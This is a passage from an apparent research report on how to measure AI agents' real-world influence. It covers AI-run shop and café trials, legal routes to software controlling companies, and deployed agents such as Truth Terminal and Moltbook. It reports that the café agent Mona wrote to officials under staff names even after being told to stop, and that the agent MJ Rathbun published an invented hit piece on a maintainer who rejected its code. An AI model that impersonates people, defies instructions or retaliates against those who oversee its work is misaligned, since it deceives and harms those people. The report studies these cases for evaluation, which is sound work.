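The setup was the most impressive part. Mona arranged electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits to handle food and seat customers outdoors, advertised for staff, and opened accounts with bread and pastry wholesalers. The catering firm imagined at the start of this report began in much the same way, but here officials and suppliers who were not taking part in an experiment gave an AI agent what it asked for. This is better evidence of influence than any sales figure from the trials, even though many ordinary cafés get the same kinds of permits and accounts.

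It is less clear whether the officials knew they were dealing with an AI. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona wrote to the alcohol licensing department under an Andon Labs employee's name because it reasoned that officials would answer a human faster. After being told to stop, it did the same under another colleague's name. An official who replies to a named person may not be willing to trust an AI, so a trial that counted the reply as the agent's own achievement would credit it with a response that may have depended on the employee's name.

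Running the café went less well. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café with no stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put the oddest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the café had too much bread on some days and so little on others that the baristas had to drop sandwiches from the menu. In the same article, Hanna Petersson of Andon Labs explains that Mona could process only a limited amount of text at once, so it lost track of old orders when they dropped out of view. It lost track of 6,000 napkins this way, and could presumably also lose track of what it had promised a supplier.

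By November the café was doing worse. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, reported on 12 November that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost as much as the café took in, or more. The May figures were published by 12 May, so they imply sales of at least $210 a day in the opening weeks. Assuming a typical purchase is roughly $8, ten purchases would bring in $80, which means daily sales had fallen by more than 60%.

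The Vietnamese news site Kenh14 gives a likely reason in *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"* (2026), which appears to retell the same reporting. During the summer, after noticing that the café was throwing away unsold pastries, Mona stopped ordering fresh food altogether. By November the only food left was a plastic-wrapped chocolate ball. A barista said that groups came in at lunchtime, asked for food and left, some vowing never to return. The sales records would show every wasted pastry but not the customers who walked out, which may be why the decision seemed sensible to Mona.

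Andon Labs had meanwhile switched Mona to a newer OpenAI model. Kenh14's opening summary places the decision about food after the switch, but the barista dates the decision to the summer, and the article describes the switch as preparation for winter. The bad policy may therefore have been in place before the new model took over, and customers may already have given up on the café.

The café was also still open in November, although its original budget had nearly run out by May, so Andon Labs has presumably put in more money. An ordinary owner with these results would have had to persuade a lender, which would itself have been a test of influence.

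### What the agents started with

To measure how much influence an agent can gain, evaluators have to subtract what people gave it. This isn't simple, because influence compounds, so a little help at the start can account for a large part of the result.

| Trial | What the agent did | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| App Store, 2026 | Wrote the app, completed the forms and passed review | A developer account, about $1,000, the set-up and five interventions |
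| Project Vend, 2025 | Chose, priced and sold goods | A site and customers inside friendly companies, restocking, checks on payments and rescue from bad contracts |
| Andon Market, from April 2026 | Planned and stocked the shop, and selected two workers | $100,000, a lease, a legal employer for the workers, and a story that newspapers wanted |
| Andon Café, from April 2026 | Arranged permits, utilities, wholesale accounts and staff | Over $21,000, a lease, Andon Labs' name and probably later funding |

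The Andon trials lack a human-run shop for comparison, so we can't tell whether the agent did worse than a beginner would have, or whether the money was too little for anyone. Many new cafés lose money in their first months, and a competent person with $21,000 and a site in Stockholm might have lost it too. Four confounds (other factors that could explain the results) also affect the trials in different ways.

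**Novelty custom** inflates early sales. Suppose two shops each make 1,000 sales in their first month, but curious visitors who never come back account for 900 sales at the first shop and 100 at the second. Their accounts for that month would look identical, yet if everything else stays the same, the first shop will make about 100 sales in the second month and the second shop about 900. Novelty can also make an agent look worse than it is, as in the early days of Project Vend, when much of the fun for customers was seeing what Claudius would give away.

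**Human rescue** is harder to judge, because getting help is part of influence. A shopkeeper whose neighbour warns her about an illegal contract has an ally, but Anthropic's employees warned Claudius because it was their company's experiment. They would not have spent months looking after a stranger's vending machine. Kapoor and colleagues are right to allow help with crashes and puzzles when they test whether an agent can publish an app, but assessors testing influence would need to separate help the agent earned from help that came with the experiment.

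The result of a single run depends too much on luck. Andon Market is one shop, and a different location or a warmer spring might have changed its sales considerably. If shops behave even a little like the songs in the Music Lab experiment, a shop that has one bad year in Stockholm could still have quite good prospects elsewhere.

**Model changes midway** make it hard to tell which system the results describe. Between the phases of Project Vend, Anthropic changed the model, tools, instructions, number of sites and management, while the customers changed on their own. Anthropic acknowledges that the phases had no clean boundary. The profits therefore show that some combination of these changes helped, but Anthropic's guesses about which ones mattered are plausible but untested. The problem is worse in the café, where the second model started with the first one's reputation. A year of trading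 under three models therefore shouldn't be treated as three separate tests of the same job.

Of these confounds, novelty and rescue mostly helped the agents, yet the shop and the café appear to have lost money. That is fair evidence that these models, with this amount of effort behind them, could not turn a modest sum into a growing business. It is weaker evidence about models from late 2026, because neither Andon Market nor the café began with a model as strong as GPT-6 Astra, which earns about twice as much as Claude Opus 4.6 in Andon Labs' simulated year.

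The trials also tested only one route to influence, running a shop. A shop has to cover its rent from small sales, while a consultancy or an online service might need almost no premises. A charity appeal would isolate people's willingness to help, since donors receive nothing in return. AI Village, a project the organisation AI Digest began in April 2025, gives several agents their own computers, a shared group chat and open-ended goals. These goals have included raising money for charity. Kapoor and colleagues put the project's cost at about $50,000 a year and report that people were involved only in setting it up. They note that models from late 2025 could keep working for weeks, but that the agents also made things up and got stuck in loops.

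As with sales in a shop, the agents' costs have to be subtracted from the donations to such a project. If the agents raised $5,000 in a year, they would have cost ten times that. The total also wouldn't show whether donors responded to the agents' appeal or wanted to support an experiment they enjoyed watching.

### What a better trial would record

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that assessors running open-world evaluations state what capability they are measuring, document every human intervention, publish the logs, monitor the agent as it works, rehearse first and report the cost. They recommend live monitoring partly because AI Village's agents had tried to send hundreds of unsolicited e-mails. Most earlier trials neglected at least one of these six practices. All of them would improve a test of influence, but two need adjustment.

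Field trials are hard to rehearse because the people involved remember earlier attempts. Kapoor and colleagues could test their software without submitting anything to Apple, but an agent can't rehearse its first meeting with a wholesaler on the same wholesaler. Assessors could practise in another city, though wholesalers there may behave differently.

A trial's stated measures need to include more than profit, the goal that Andon Labs set its agents. A café could make money all year and still have little influence to build on, if everyone who dealt with it decided never to deal with it again.

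The most useful addition would be a record of how counterparties change their terms. Assessors could note how many days each supplier allows for payment on the first, third and tenth orders, and whether it offers similar terms to other new customers. They could also note whether each of the business's customers has been before, knows that an AI runs the business, or came because of a news report. A weekly count of people who leave without buying would have been especially valuable in Stockholm. These records would cost little compared with rent and would show social feedback as it happens.

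Each piece of help needs a similar entry recording who gave it, whether the agent asked for it, and whether the helper would have done the same for an unknown firm. The accounts should include everything people supplied free or below cost, such as rent, wages, staff time and the model itself. Otherwise, a café that is losing money could appear to break even because its owner pays for the model.

Comparison groups would cost more, but not prohibitively. Suppose that Andon Labs opened ten cafés, each with the Stockholm budget, and randomly assigned five to AI managers and five to people. The starting budgets would total about $210,000, less than the estimated $242,000 for 299 simulated years with Astra. Under the assumptions used earlier for two businesses, five cafés per group could reveal a difference of three percentage points in monthly growth, but only after three years.

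With several cafés, the assessors could also control for some of the confounds. They could keep each model for a fixed period and then replace it at a random half of the AI-run sites, which would show how much difference the new model made. At some sites, the agent could approach suppliers on behalf of a new company without mentioning Andon Labs or the experiment. If those suppliers demanded cash while the others gave credit, the difference would roughly measure how much Andon Labs's name had helped. Concealing the experiment would raise ethical problems, since the suppliers would be taking risks they had not knowingly accepted.

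The owners would also need to fix in advance how much money each café could lose, and let it close if it reached that limit. A café that can always draw on its founders' money never has to convince a sceptical lender, and suppliers who know this may extend credit because they trust the founders rather than the agent. With a firm limit, the owners could see in a café's last few months which suppliers, staff and customers stayed when they had something to lose.

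## Legal standing: what law and registration tests can show

An unpaid supplier in Stockholm would have to sue the company behind the café, since a court can't collect a debt from the model that placed the order. The order still bound the company because the model had delegated authority, though it lacked legal personhood, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. Software can also have practical control of a legal entity, as when people own a company on paper but a program makes its decisions. The law treats these three positions differently, and assessors would look for them in different places, though people often confuse them.

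### Personhood, control and delegated authority

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued, and it need not be human. Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, describes two theories of who qualifies. Under the dominant theory, a legal person is anything to which the law gives rights or duties, which is how companies, ships and cities qualify. The "bundle" theory treats personhood as a collection of particular rights and liabilities, so an entity might have some and lack others.

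According to Pearson's *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, AI agents cannot legally hold assets today. The European Parliament raised the idea of electronic personhood for robots in 2017, but the European Commission shelved it. In 2026 President Milei of Argentina proposed letting AI agents own and manage their own corporations. An assessor can check whether a system has legal personhood by reading statutes and court rulings, but the answer doesn't indicate how capable the system is, because it is the same for every system in the jurisdiction.

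Control of a company is harder to observe. The law professor Shawn Bayern notes in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019) that software can direct some of a company's activities to the same extent that a contract can. A post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs (2016) describes a more gradual route, in which autonomous systems become so useful that people grow complacent and leave them in charge. The company register would not show this change, because the listed directors would stay the same.

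An assessor would have to look inside a company to see whether control has passed from its director to an AI agent. Suppose the director approves all 500 of the agent's proposals in one month. She may have given up control, or the proposals may have been good. With the owners' agreement, the assessor could slip 20 harmful proposals in among the real ones and block any she approved from taking effect. If she rejects 19 of them, she still controls the company, but if she approves 19, the agent probably does.

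Delegated authority is already ordinary. Bayern expects nearly all lawyers to say that software can make a contract only on behalf of another legal actor, and an agent that works for a shop makes contracts on the shop's behalf. An assessor can find the formal extent of the agent's authority in card limits, bank mandates and the owner's instructions.

### A company with no members

Company law may already offer software something close to personhood. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (Bayern, 2014), Bayern suggested a limited liability company (LLC) with no members as a legal structure for software that does business on its own account. An LLC's owners are its members, and a private contract, the operating agreement, sets out how it runs. His later essay gives four steps:

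1. A founder creates an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. The founder has the LLC adopt an operating agreement under which it acts as a particular piece of software decides.
3. The founder transfers to the LLC any equipment the software runs on and any intellectual property rights that restrict it.
4. The founder leaves, and the LLC has no members.

The LLC is still the legal person. It owns the property and makes the contracts, but no human inside it can overrule the software. Regulators can still prohibit the LLC's activities, and the state can seek to dissolve it. If somebody sued, the software would need to get a lawyer, or the LLC could lose by default. Bayern thinks the founder could solve this by hiring a lawyer in advance.

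The main objection comes from Bayern's principal critic, Scherer (2018), in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues*. As Bayern reports it, the argument is that courts would not let an LLC continue after its founder and only member had left, because this would defeat the purpose of the statutes even if it fitted their wording. Work by Lauren Scholz suggests that a court might find the operating agreement too vague to enforce if the agreement defers to software in an open-ended way. Lynn LoPucki is more worried about the consequences, and writes that the survival of the human race may depend on rejecting Bayern's premises.

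Bayern replies that courts enforce much vaguer agreements, and that the founder could make this one as precise as necessary. He also proposes two ways to avoid an LLC with no members. In the first, the founder creates two LLCs, makes each a member of the other, and leaves both. Delaware's corporation statute stops shares held in this circular way from voting, but LLC statutes typically have no such rule. In the second, the LLC keeps its human members but makes it practically impossible for them to change anything. Bayern (2019) asks whether an LLC with no members really differs from one with thousands who can act only unanimously.

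He argues that one permissive state would be enough, because other states leave a company's internal governance to the law of its home state. According to the Oxford post, however, it is unclear how far other countries would tolerate novel uses of a foreign type of company.

Bayern and Scherer are both predicting what judges would do, and a judge who disliked the result might well find a reason to prevent it. Courts seem more likely to accept the circular version than the memberless one, because each LLC in it has a member. Banks could be a bigger obstacle than courts because they have to identify their customers. Pearson thinks that letting AI agents pass these checks with digital credentials would require significant regulatory change.

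Even if Bayern is right, the existence of such a company would be weak evidence of an AI's capability. A human founder carries out all four steps, and Bayern says the software could be as simple as an automated escrow agent, which holds money until both sides of a deal have done their part. A more informative test would be whether a model could persuade somebody to become the founder, or keep the LLC going for ten years afterwards.

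### State laws on AI personhood

At least four US states have enacted laws that exclude AI from legal personhood, and others have considered doing so.

| State | Status | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Enacted 2022 | Bars any grant of personhood to AI |
| North Dakota | Enacted 2023 | Excludes AI from the general definition of "person" |
| Utah | Enacted 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise AI personhood |
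| Tennessee | Enacted 2026 | Excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and machines from the definition of "person" |
| Oklahoma | Passed the House in 2026, stalled in the Senate | Would have declared that AI systems are not persons |
| Ohio | Proposed | Would bar AI from personhood, company office and property ownership |
| Missouri | Proposed | Would bar AI from personhood and marriage |

The effect of a state law on AI personhood depends on its wording. The Utah Legislature's *Legal Personhood* (2024) binds courts, lawmakers, and agencies that make rules or decide cases. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* only defines a word, and Liebman points out that it does not prohibit AI personhood. An earlier version would have prohibited it and also denied personhood to corporations. Tennessee's law is also a definition, according to the summary on FastDemocracy, a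 site that tracks legislation.

The proposals are less settled. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that the Oklahoma bill's author may reintroduce some of his ideas in new versions. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) listed bills in Ohio, Missouri, Washington and South Carolina as pending in June. It also listed Tennessee's bill as pending, though it had become law in April, so some of the other entries may have been out of date.

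None of the four enacted laws clearly prevents software from controlling a company, because the legal person is the company. The Idaho Legislature's *Personhood Status* (2023) states that it does not revoke the status of business entities that Idaho recognised before July 2022. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman summarises, thinks that Idaho's ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations operated through AI, and that the state should repeal the ban. The drafters may not have had such companies in mind. Liebman describes the Idaho and Utah laws as reactions to campaigns for the rights of animals and nature as well as AI, and Utah's list of things that can't be persons includes plants, weather and astronomical objects.

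The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go much further. As introduced, it would void any appointment of an AI system as a company's officer, director, manager or similar role. It would also attribute all assets that an AI system generates or manages to the person responsible for the system. The bill would probably cover Bayern's LLC if somebody formed it in Ohio, but an LLC formed in a more permissive state could argue that Ohio must respect its internal arrangements.

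Even the Ohio bill assumes that people and companies will go on using AI, and it makes the owner or user responsible for any harm the AI causes. An agent with a payment card and an owner willing to let it act could therefore do much the same business in all seven states, and assessors who looked only at legal personhood would miss nearly all of it.

### Whose standing did the trials measure?

In San Francisco, the lease and employment contracts were in Andon Labs' name, and its AI agent, Luna, paid with the corporate credit card. According to SFist, co-founder Lukas Petersson said that the company also helped with permits and other legal matters, which Luna "sometimes struggled with". Luna did not tell job candidates at the outset that their only boss would be an AI. One candidate, Felix Johnson, asked whether he would speak to a human during the interviews. Luna said no, and he still took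 the job. This is some evidence that people will work under an AI, but Andon Labs guaranteed his pay.

The Stockholm agent, Mona, did more of the legal work itself, but the permits and wholesale accounts it obtained presumably belong to the company that runs the café.

One way to tell whose legal standing a trial measured is to imagine separating the agent from the company. If Andon Labs switched Mona off, the company could keep its lease, permits and wholesale accounts, but Mona would have to apply for new ones if it went to work for another café. The café stayed open when Andon Labs replaced the model behind Mona, which suggests that its legal position did not depend on which model was in charge. Nearly all the standing therefore belonged to the company. Mona contributed skill in adding to it, which an assessor could measure by listing every legal task and recording who completed it.

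### Possible proxies for delegated authority

The amount an agent may commit without approval is easy to record but can mislead. An agent with a limit of £500 per order could commit £20,000 a day by placing 40 orders, so the total it can commit before anybody checks is more informative. Both figures depend on the owner's attitude to risk as well as the agent's ability, and a careless owner might give a poor model a limit of £10,000. A change in the limit is better evidence, because if an owner doubles it after six months of sensible orders, the agent has probably earned some trust.

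Counting the accounts an agent controls gives too much weight to trivial ones, since fifty e-mail addresses provide less standing than one business bank account. This is partly because opening the bank account requires an identity check. In RepliBench, a set of tests the UK AI Security Institute published in 2025, the models of the time struggled with tasks that involved passing such checks. An agent might avoid them by paying a person to open an account, as Pearson points out, so the name on an account doesn't reliably show who controls it. It is also unclear what counts as one agent, because several programs can call the same model and one program can call several models. Assessors could avoid this problem by adding up the accounts controlled by all of one owner's agents.

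The length of an agent's authority matters less than how quickly somebody can end it. A ten-year mandate that the owner can cancel by phone gives the agent less security than a one-year contract that nobody can change. In Bayern's LLC with thousands of members, the software's authority might have no practical end. An owner could test how quickly an agent's authority ends by withdrawing it without warning and timing how long the agent's card, passwords and supplier accounts keep working. If wholesalers were still filling its orders a week later, the owner would have less control in practice than on paper.

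The best of these proxies is probably whether other people accept the agent's commitments, because counterparties are free to refuse. Assessors could record how often suppliers ask for a deposit, a guarantee or a human signature. However, a supplier may accept an order only because it could sue the agent's owner. Pearson cites Steven Shavell's "judgment-proof problem", in which liability deters an actor only up to the value of the assets a court could seize. A cautious supplier would therefore want to know how much money the owner has before relying on the agent's promise.

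An experiment could partly separate trust in the agent from trust in the money. Suppose the same agent orders goods for two new companies, one with £1,000 in the bank and the other with £100,000, and tells each supplier that company's balance. If suppliers give credit only to the richer company, they are relying on its money. If they give the same credit to both, they may trust the agent or ignore the balance.

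### Mock and real registries

An assessor can test company registration in a sandbox by copying a state's form and having a program check whether the model has chosen an available name, given an address and paid the fee. This shows whether the model can complete the form, which matters because a model that can't won't register a company without help. But a mock registry makes only the checks its designers thought of. If a model invents a director, much as the agent in the App Store trial invented a phone number, the result depends on whether the designers wrote a rule against it, and doesn't show whether a real official would notice.

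A test at a real registry can show whether a model can get applications approved, but the result also depends on the registry's own strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a model submits 50 applications in each of two states, and officials approve 45 in the first and 20 in the second. The model was equally capable in both. If experienced clerks with the same information would have got 46 and 21 approvals, the model is about as good as the clerks, and the large difference between the states comes from their registries. If ten of the 45 approved applications contained false details, the test has also revealed a weakness in the first state's checks.

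Neither kind of test would show who controls the company afterwards. In Bayern's outline, the founder files paperwork with the state only when creating the LLC, and hands control to the software later through a private agreement. A year after registration, the public record could look the same whether the founder or the software was running the company.

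## Observation of AI systems already in use

AI systems already post on social media, receive money, send work to strangers and advise millions of people. Unlike a sandbox, these settings involve real people who can refuse, who risk their own money and whose dealings with a system can last for years. Observing the systems costs almost nothing because nobody has to rent premises or recruit participants, as they do for the field trials. Evaluation awareness also matters less because there is no test to recognise.

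The observer also cannot control the conditions, and often cannot find out who made the decisions, what would have happened without the AI, or how many similar systems achieved nothing.

### Who earned Truth Terminal's money?

In June 2024 Andy Ayrey, a developer in New Zealand, gave a chatbot called Truth Terminal its own account on X. He had built it from an open Llama model and trained it further on conversations with a modified version of Claude, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*. In July the investor Marc Andreessen bargained with the bot in public and sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. On 10 October somebody launched a joke cryptocurrency, GOAT, which the bot endorsed (Blockworks' *Preaching the Goatse gospel* gives the dates). By the following week all the GOAT in existence was worth just under $300 million at market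 prices, and the bot's wallet held more than $500,000, as reported in Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?*

The wallet's contents amounted to about 0.17% of the currency's total value, though some people on X counted the whole value as the bot's own fortune. Selling a large holding of a joke currency would also probably have lowered the price.

It is hard to say how much of the $500,000 the bot itself earned, because several people were involved. Ayrey created its bitcoin wallet, controls its account and monitors its posts, although he told DL News that he had deleted only two. Andreessen described his payment as a research grant to the bot and its creator. An anonymous developer made the cryptocurrency GOAT. The Information reports that the bot promoted it without prompting from Ayrey. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin*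 reports that Ayrey admitted the bot runs semi-autonomously and often relies on human discretion. Both accounts could be true if the model wrote the endorsement unprompted and Ayrey chose to leave it up.

The credit can't be divided into percentages here. Nobody would have had a reason to create GOAT without the bot's posts, and few people might have read those posts without Andreessen, since the bot had only a few dozen followers at first. If both were necessary, removing either would remove the whole result, so each could be given 100% of the credit. The episode is decent evidence that a model's writing can attract money when a person runs its account and a celebrity promotes it. It provides little evidence about whether the model could have opened a wallet, kept the money safe or used it to gain anything else.

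### Agents and owners on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its agents appeared to found a religion, write manifestos against humanity and invent a private language. By 2 February the site reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). But the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated all of these agents, roughly 88 each, and a flaw in the site let people post as any agent.

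Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to separate the agents' own activity from their owners'. Most agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent regularly, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and perhaps post. An owner who tells the agent to post immediately makes the gaps between its posts less regular. Li measured this irregularity by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a value of about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but give a value well above 1. Li classed agents below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

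Only 9,838 of the 55,932 agents in the data had made the five posts Li required to classify them. Li classified 15.3% of these as autonomous, 54.8% as human-influenced and the rest as unclear. Li also traced six themes that had attracted wide attention, including the religion and the manifestos, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

This is a clever use of limited data, but timing is a rough proxy for autonomy. An owner can instruct an agent to advertise a cryptocurrency every four hours, and the agent will look autonomous while following those instructions. Li had no agents whose true status was known, so the main check was an outage, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the agents that posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as a sign that attentive owners returned first. But elsewhere Li attributes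 a rise in autonomous agents after the restart to scheduled agents returning before their owners, which is the opposite order. Li also gives the length of the outage as 44 hours, though the start and end times in the paper are 68 hours apart. The exact percentages are therefore not very reliable. The broader finding that owners influenced much of the activity is more reliable, because it also fits what Wiz found.

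Even a perfectly scheduled agent depends on its owner in other ways. *When Agents Talk* (2026) compares Moltbook agents to programmable personas, because owners write the files that set the agents' beliefs, tone and topics. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) cites evidence that an agent's behaviour follows its personality file more than it follows other agents' reactions. The same paper notes that some agents can edit this file themselves, so an observer with the file might not know whether the owner or the agent wrote it.

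A human-directed post is a false alarm for someone worried about AI systems that pursue their own goals, but the owner's involvement is part of the concern for someone worried about people who use AI to gain power. Four Moltbook accounts, perhaps run by one person, wrote 131,399 comments, almost all on one day. These were about a third of the comments Li first collected, but the accounts' share fell to 0.5% after the platform intervened. A few people with software can evidently produce an enormous amount of text, but there is no sign that whoever ran these accounts gained anything lasting from it.

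Moltbook's agents also formed few relationships that could develop into alliances. When one agent commented on another's post, the second reciprocated about 1% of the time, compared with 20–30% in typical human networks. Li's data covered only 11.6% of all comments, so the true rate may be higher. Meta bought the site in March, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

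### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. Users objected so strongly that the company temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying customers, according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). In early 2026 OpenAI announced that other companies' software would lose access to GPT-4o in February. Under the hashtag #keep4o, users described GPT-4o as a companion and a substitute for a therapist, and called its successors cold.

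*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign and found signs of a personal bond with the model in 402 (27%). Other users had built their work around how it behaved or resented losing the choice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts, of which 6,262 concerned collective action to save the model.

Some of these users come fairly close to the working definition of an ally, since they kept spending time on the campaign when they could have switched to another model. Posting a complaint is a small sacrifice, but it may have been enough, because OpenAI partly reversed its decision in 2025.

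None of this shows that GPT-4o sought users' support or could have directed it. One researcher quoted in press coverage warned that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. That could happen without the model planning it. If developers train a model on users' ratings and users rate warm replies highly, the result may be a model that people will defend.

We also don't know how many people would have protested if OpenAI had withdrawn a colder but equally useful model with as little notice. If two in every 1,000 regular users had done so, compared with three in 1,000 for GPT-4o, its warmth would account for only a third of the protest. We can't get either rate from the studies of the campaign, because they start with people who were already posting about it and leave out users who switched to GPT-5 without comment.

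To investigate whether GPT-4o directed anyone, OpenAI could check its chat records for cases where the model suggested a petition before the user mentioned one. In a stronger test, OpenAI would give a random half of users a version that declined to discuss its own withdrawal, then compare how many in each half joined the campaign.

### An attack on a software maintainer

In February 2026 an AI agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change to matplotlib, a free program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected the change because the project requires that a human understand any new code. The agent then published a blog post about him. Shambaugh reports in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post accused him of prejudice and insecurity and presented invented details as fact.

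Shambaugh decides what goes into widely used software, so this was a crude attempt at institutional influence. It failed. He describes the attack as ineffectual, and the agent later apologised.

The agent's owner then came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it in advance. The owner claimed to have given the agent very little guidance, usually telling it to answer comments without asking. The agent's personality file described it as a programming god and included an instruction not to stand down. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh puts the odds at 75% that the agent acted without instruction or approval, 20% that the owner directed or approved the attack, and 5% that a human was pretending to be an AI. These are one careful person's guesses, based only on the agent's public activity and the owner's account, which nobody could verify.

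Even if we knew for certain who wrote the post, we wouldn't know how often agents do such things. One attack means a rate of 5% if maintainers rejected code from 20 agents that month, but 0.005% if they rejected code from 20,000. Nobody counted the agents that accepted a rejection quietly, because there was nothing to report.

The same problem affects Truth Terminal. If 10,000 bots each had a one-in-10,000 chance of getting rich, at least one would do so 63% of the time, and journalists would write about that one. Moltbook gives some idea of how many agents stop posting without anyone noticing. Of the 629 agents that Li classed as autonomous in the first part of the study, 474 posted nothing in the second part.

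Incident databases don't remove this selection effect, because they depend on what people submit. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) is a copy of Shambaugh's account. News coverage can also add errors. The technology site Ars Technica withdrew an article about this case because it contained quotations fabricated by AI, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*.

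Collections of scandals also leave out quiet successes. A maintainer who gave in to a threat would have good reason to keep it secret, and an agent that won maintainers over with polite, useful work would hardly make the news. The agents that gain the most influence may therefore be among the least likely to appear in such collections.

### A sample of ordinary conversations

A random sample avoids this problem, at least for one company's users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, with moral judgements that weren't their own, or with actions that didn't fit their values. They called this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript rarely shows what a person values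 or what they do afterwards.

A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of the three kinds of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. Severe cases included confirming a user's delusion and making many of a user's decisions in different parts of life. Opus 4.5 also rated four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment, dependence and personal vulnerability.

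Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer. About one conversation in 300 had signs of severe vulnerability. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development.

In 0.048% of conversations with Claude, there were signs that the user had adopted a false belief, and in 0.018% there were signs that the user had taken an action at odds with their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people don't always return to report regret.

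The rates could also be too high. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would miss by more than one level only when the right answer was "severe". The 0.076% of conversations rated severe amounts to only about 1,140 out of 1.5 million. If the process wrongly marked one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those ratings would be false. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

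The finding most relevant to institutional influence is that some people let a model write their messages and make their decisions. If a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day, as Sharma and colleagues assume for illustration, even the lowest rates of severe cases they found would mean at least 10,000 such conversations a day. But these people weren't acting towards a common end, and Claude gained no money or legal standing from them. The researchers also examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't tell whether the same person came back every day for a year. Such repeated contact would matter a good deal in building an alliance.

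Sharma and colleagues looked for changes over time in over 500,000 further conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models may have contributed, but users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. Every user could get the new models at around the same time, so there was no group without them to compare with.

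Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which makes it more plausible that training on ratings could produce unintended influence. In a separate test, however, a preference model that Anthropic trained to be helpful, honest and harmless neither clearly encouraged nor discouraged such replies.

### Better records and comparisons

Attribution would be easier if every agent had an identifier linked to its owner. The owner's name alone doesn't show who directed the agent, just as a company register doesn't show who runs the company. Assessors would also need a record of the agent's instructions, every change to them, who made each change and which actions a person approved. They could then check whether Ayrey approved the GOAT endorsement and when the line about not standing down was added to Rathbun's file.

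Rathbun's owner switched among models from several companies, so that no single company could see everything the agent did. Platforms and payment companies would therefore have to keep part of the record. They would also have to protect it, since a public list of owners would expose many people who had done nothing wrong. People who want to gain influence secretly would be the least likely to register. Banks and platforms could refuse agents without an identifier, but an agent could then pose as a human.

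Correcting for selection requires a count of all deployments, including the failures. Owners would have to register each agent when they start it, before anyone knows how it will do, and record its purpose, its budget and the date it stops. Ten profitable trading agents would be less impressive if the register showed that 990 others had closed. AI companies could count agents on their own services fairly easily, but not those that run open models on private computers.

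Introducing an AI system in stages would help supply the missing comparison. Suppose a chain with 40 branches plans to let an AI agent negotiate with suppliers, and starts with ten randomly chosen branches. After three months, suppliers give those branches 38 days to pay, up from 30. The 30 branches still waiting for the agent now get 35 days, also up from 30, perhaps because interest rates fell. Five of the eight extra days would therefore probably have come without the agent, but a before-and-after comparison of the first ten branches would credit it with all eight.

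AI companies could do the same with new models. If Anthropic had given Sonnet 4 to a random half of its users a few months early, it could have separated the model's effect from changes in who was using Claude. OpenAI could similarly have withdrawn GPT-4o in stages.

As more branches start using the agent, the assessor should compare each new group only with branches that are still waiting. The first ten may still be gaining influence from their early success, so using them as the baseline would make the agent look less effective than it is. Once every branch has the agent, there are no branches left to compare with. To measure three years of compounding, the assessor would have to persuade the chain to keep some branches without the agent for that long, which the chain will resist if the agent is saving money.

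The comparison will also understate what the agent achieved if its reputation at the first ten branches gets the other 30 better terms from suppliers. Choosing branches in distant towns with different suppliers would reduce this error, but this isn't possible for a chain that buys everything from one national wholesaler.

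## Harm caused by the measurement itself

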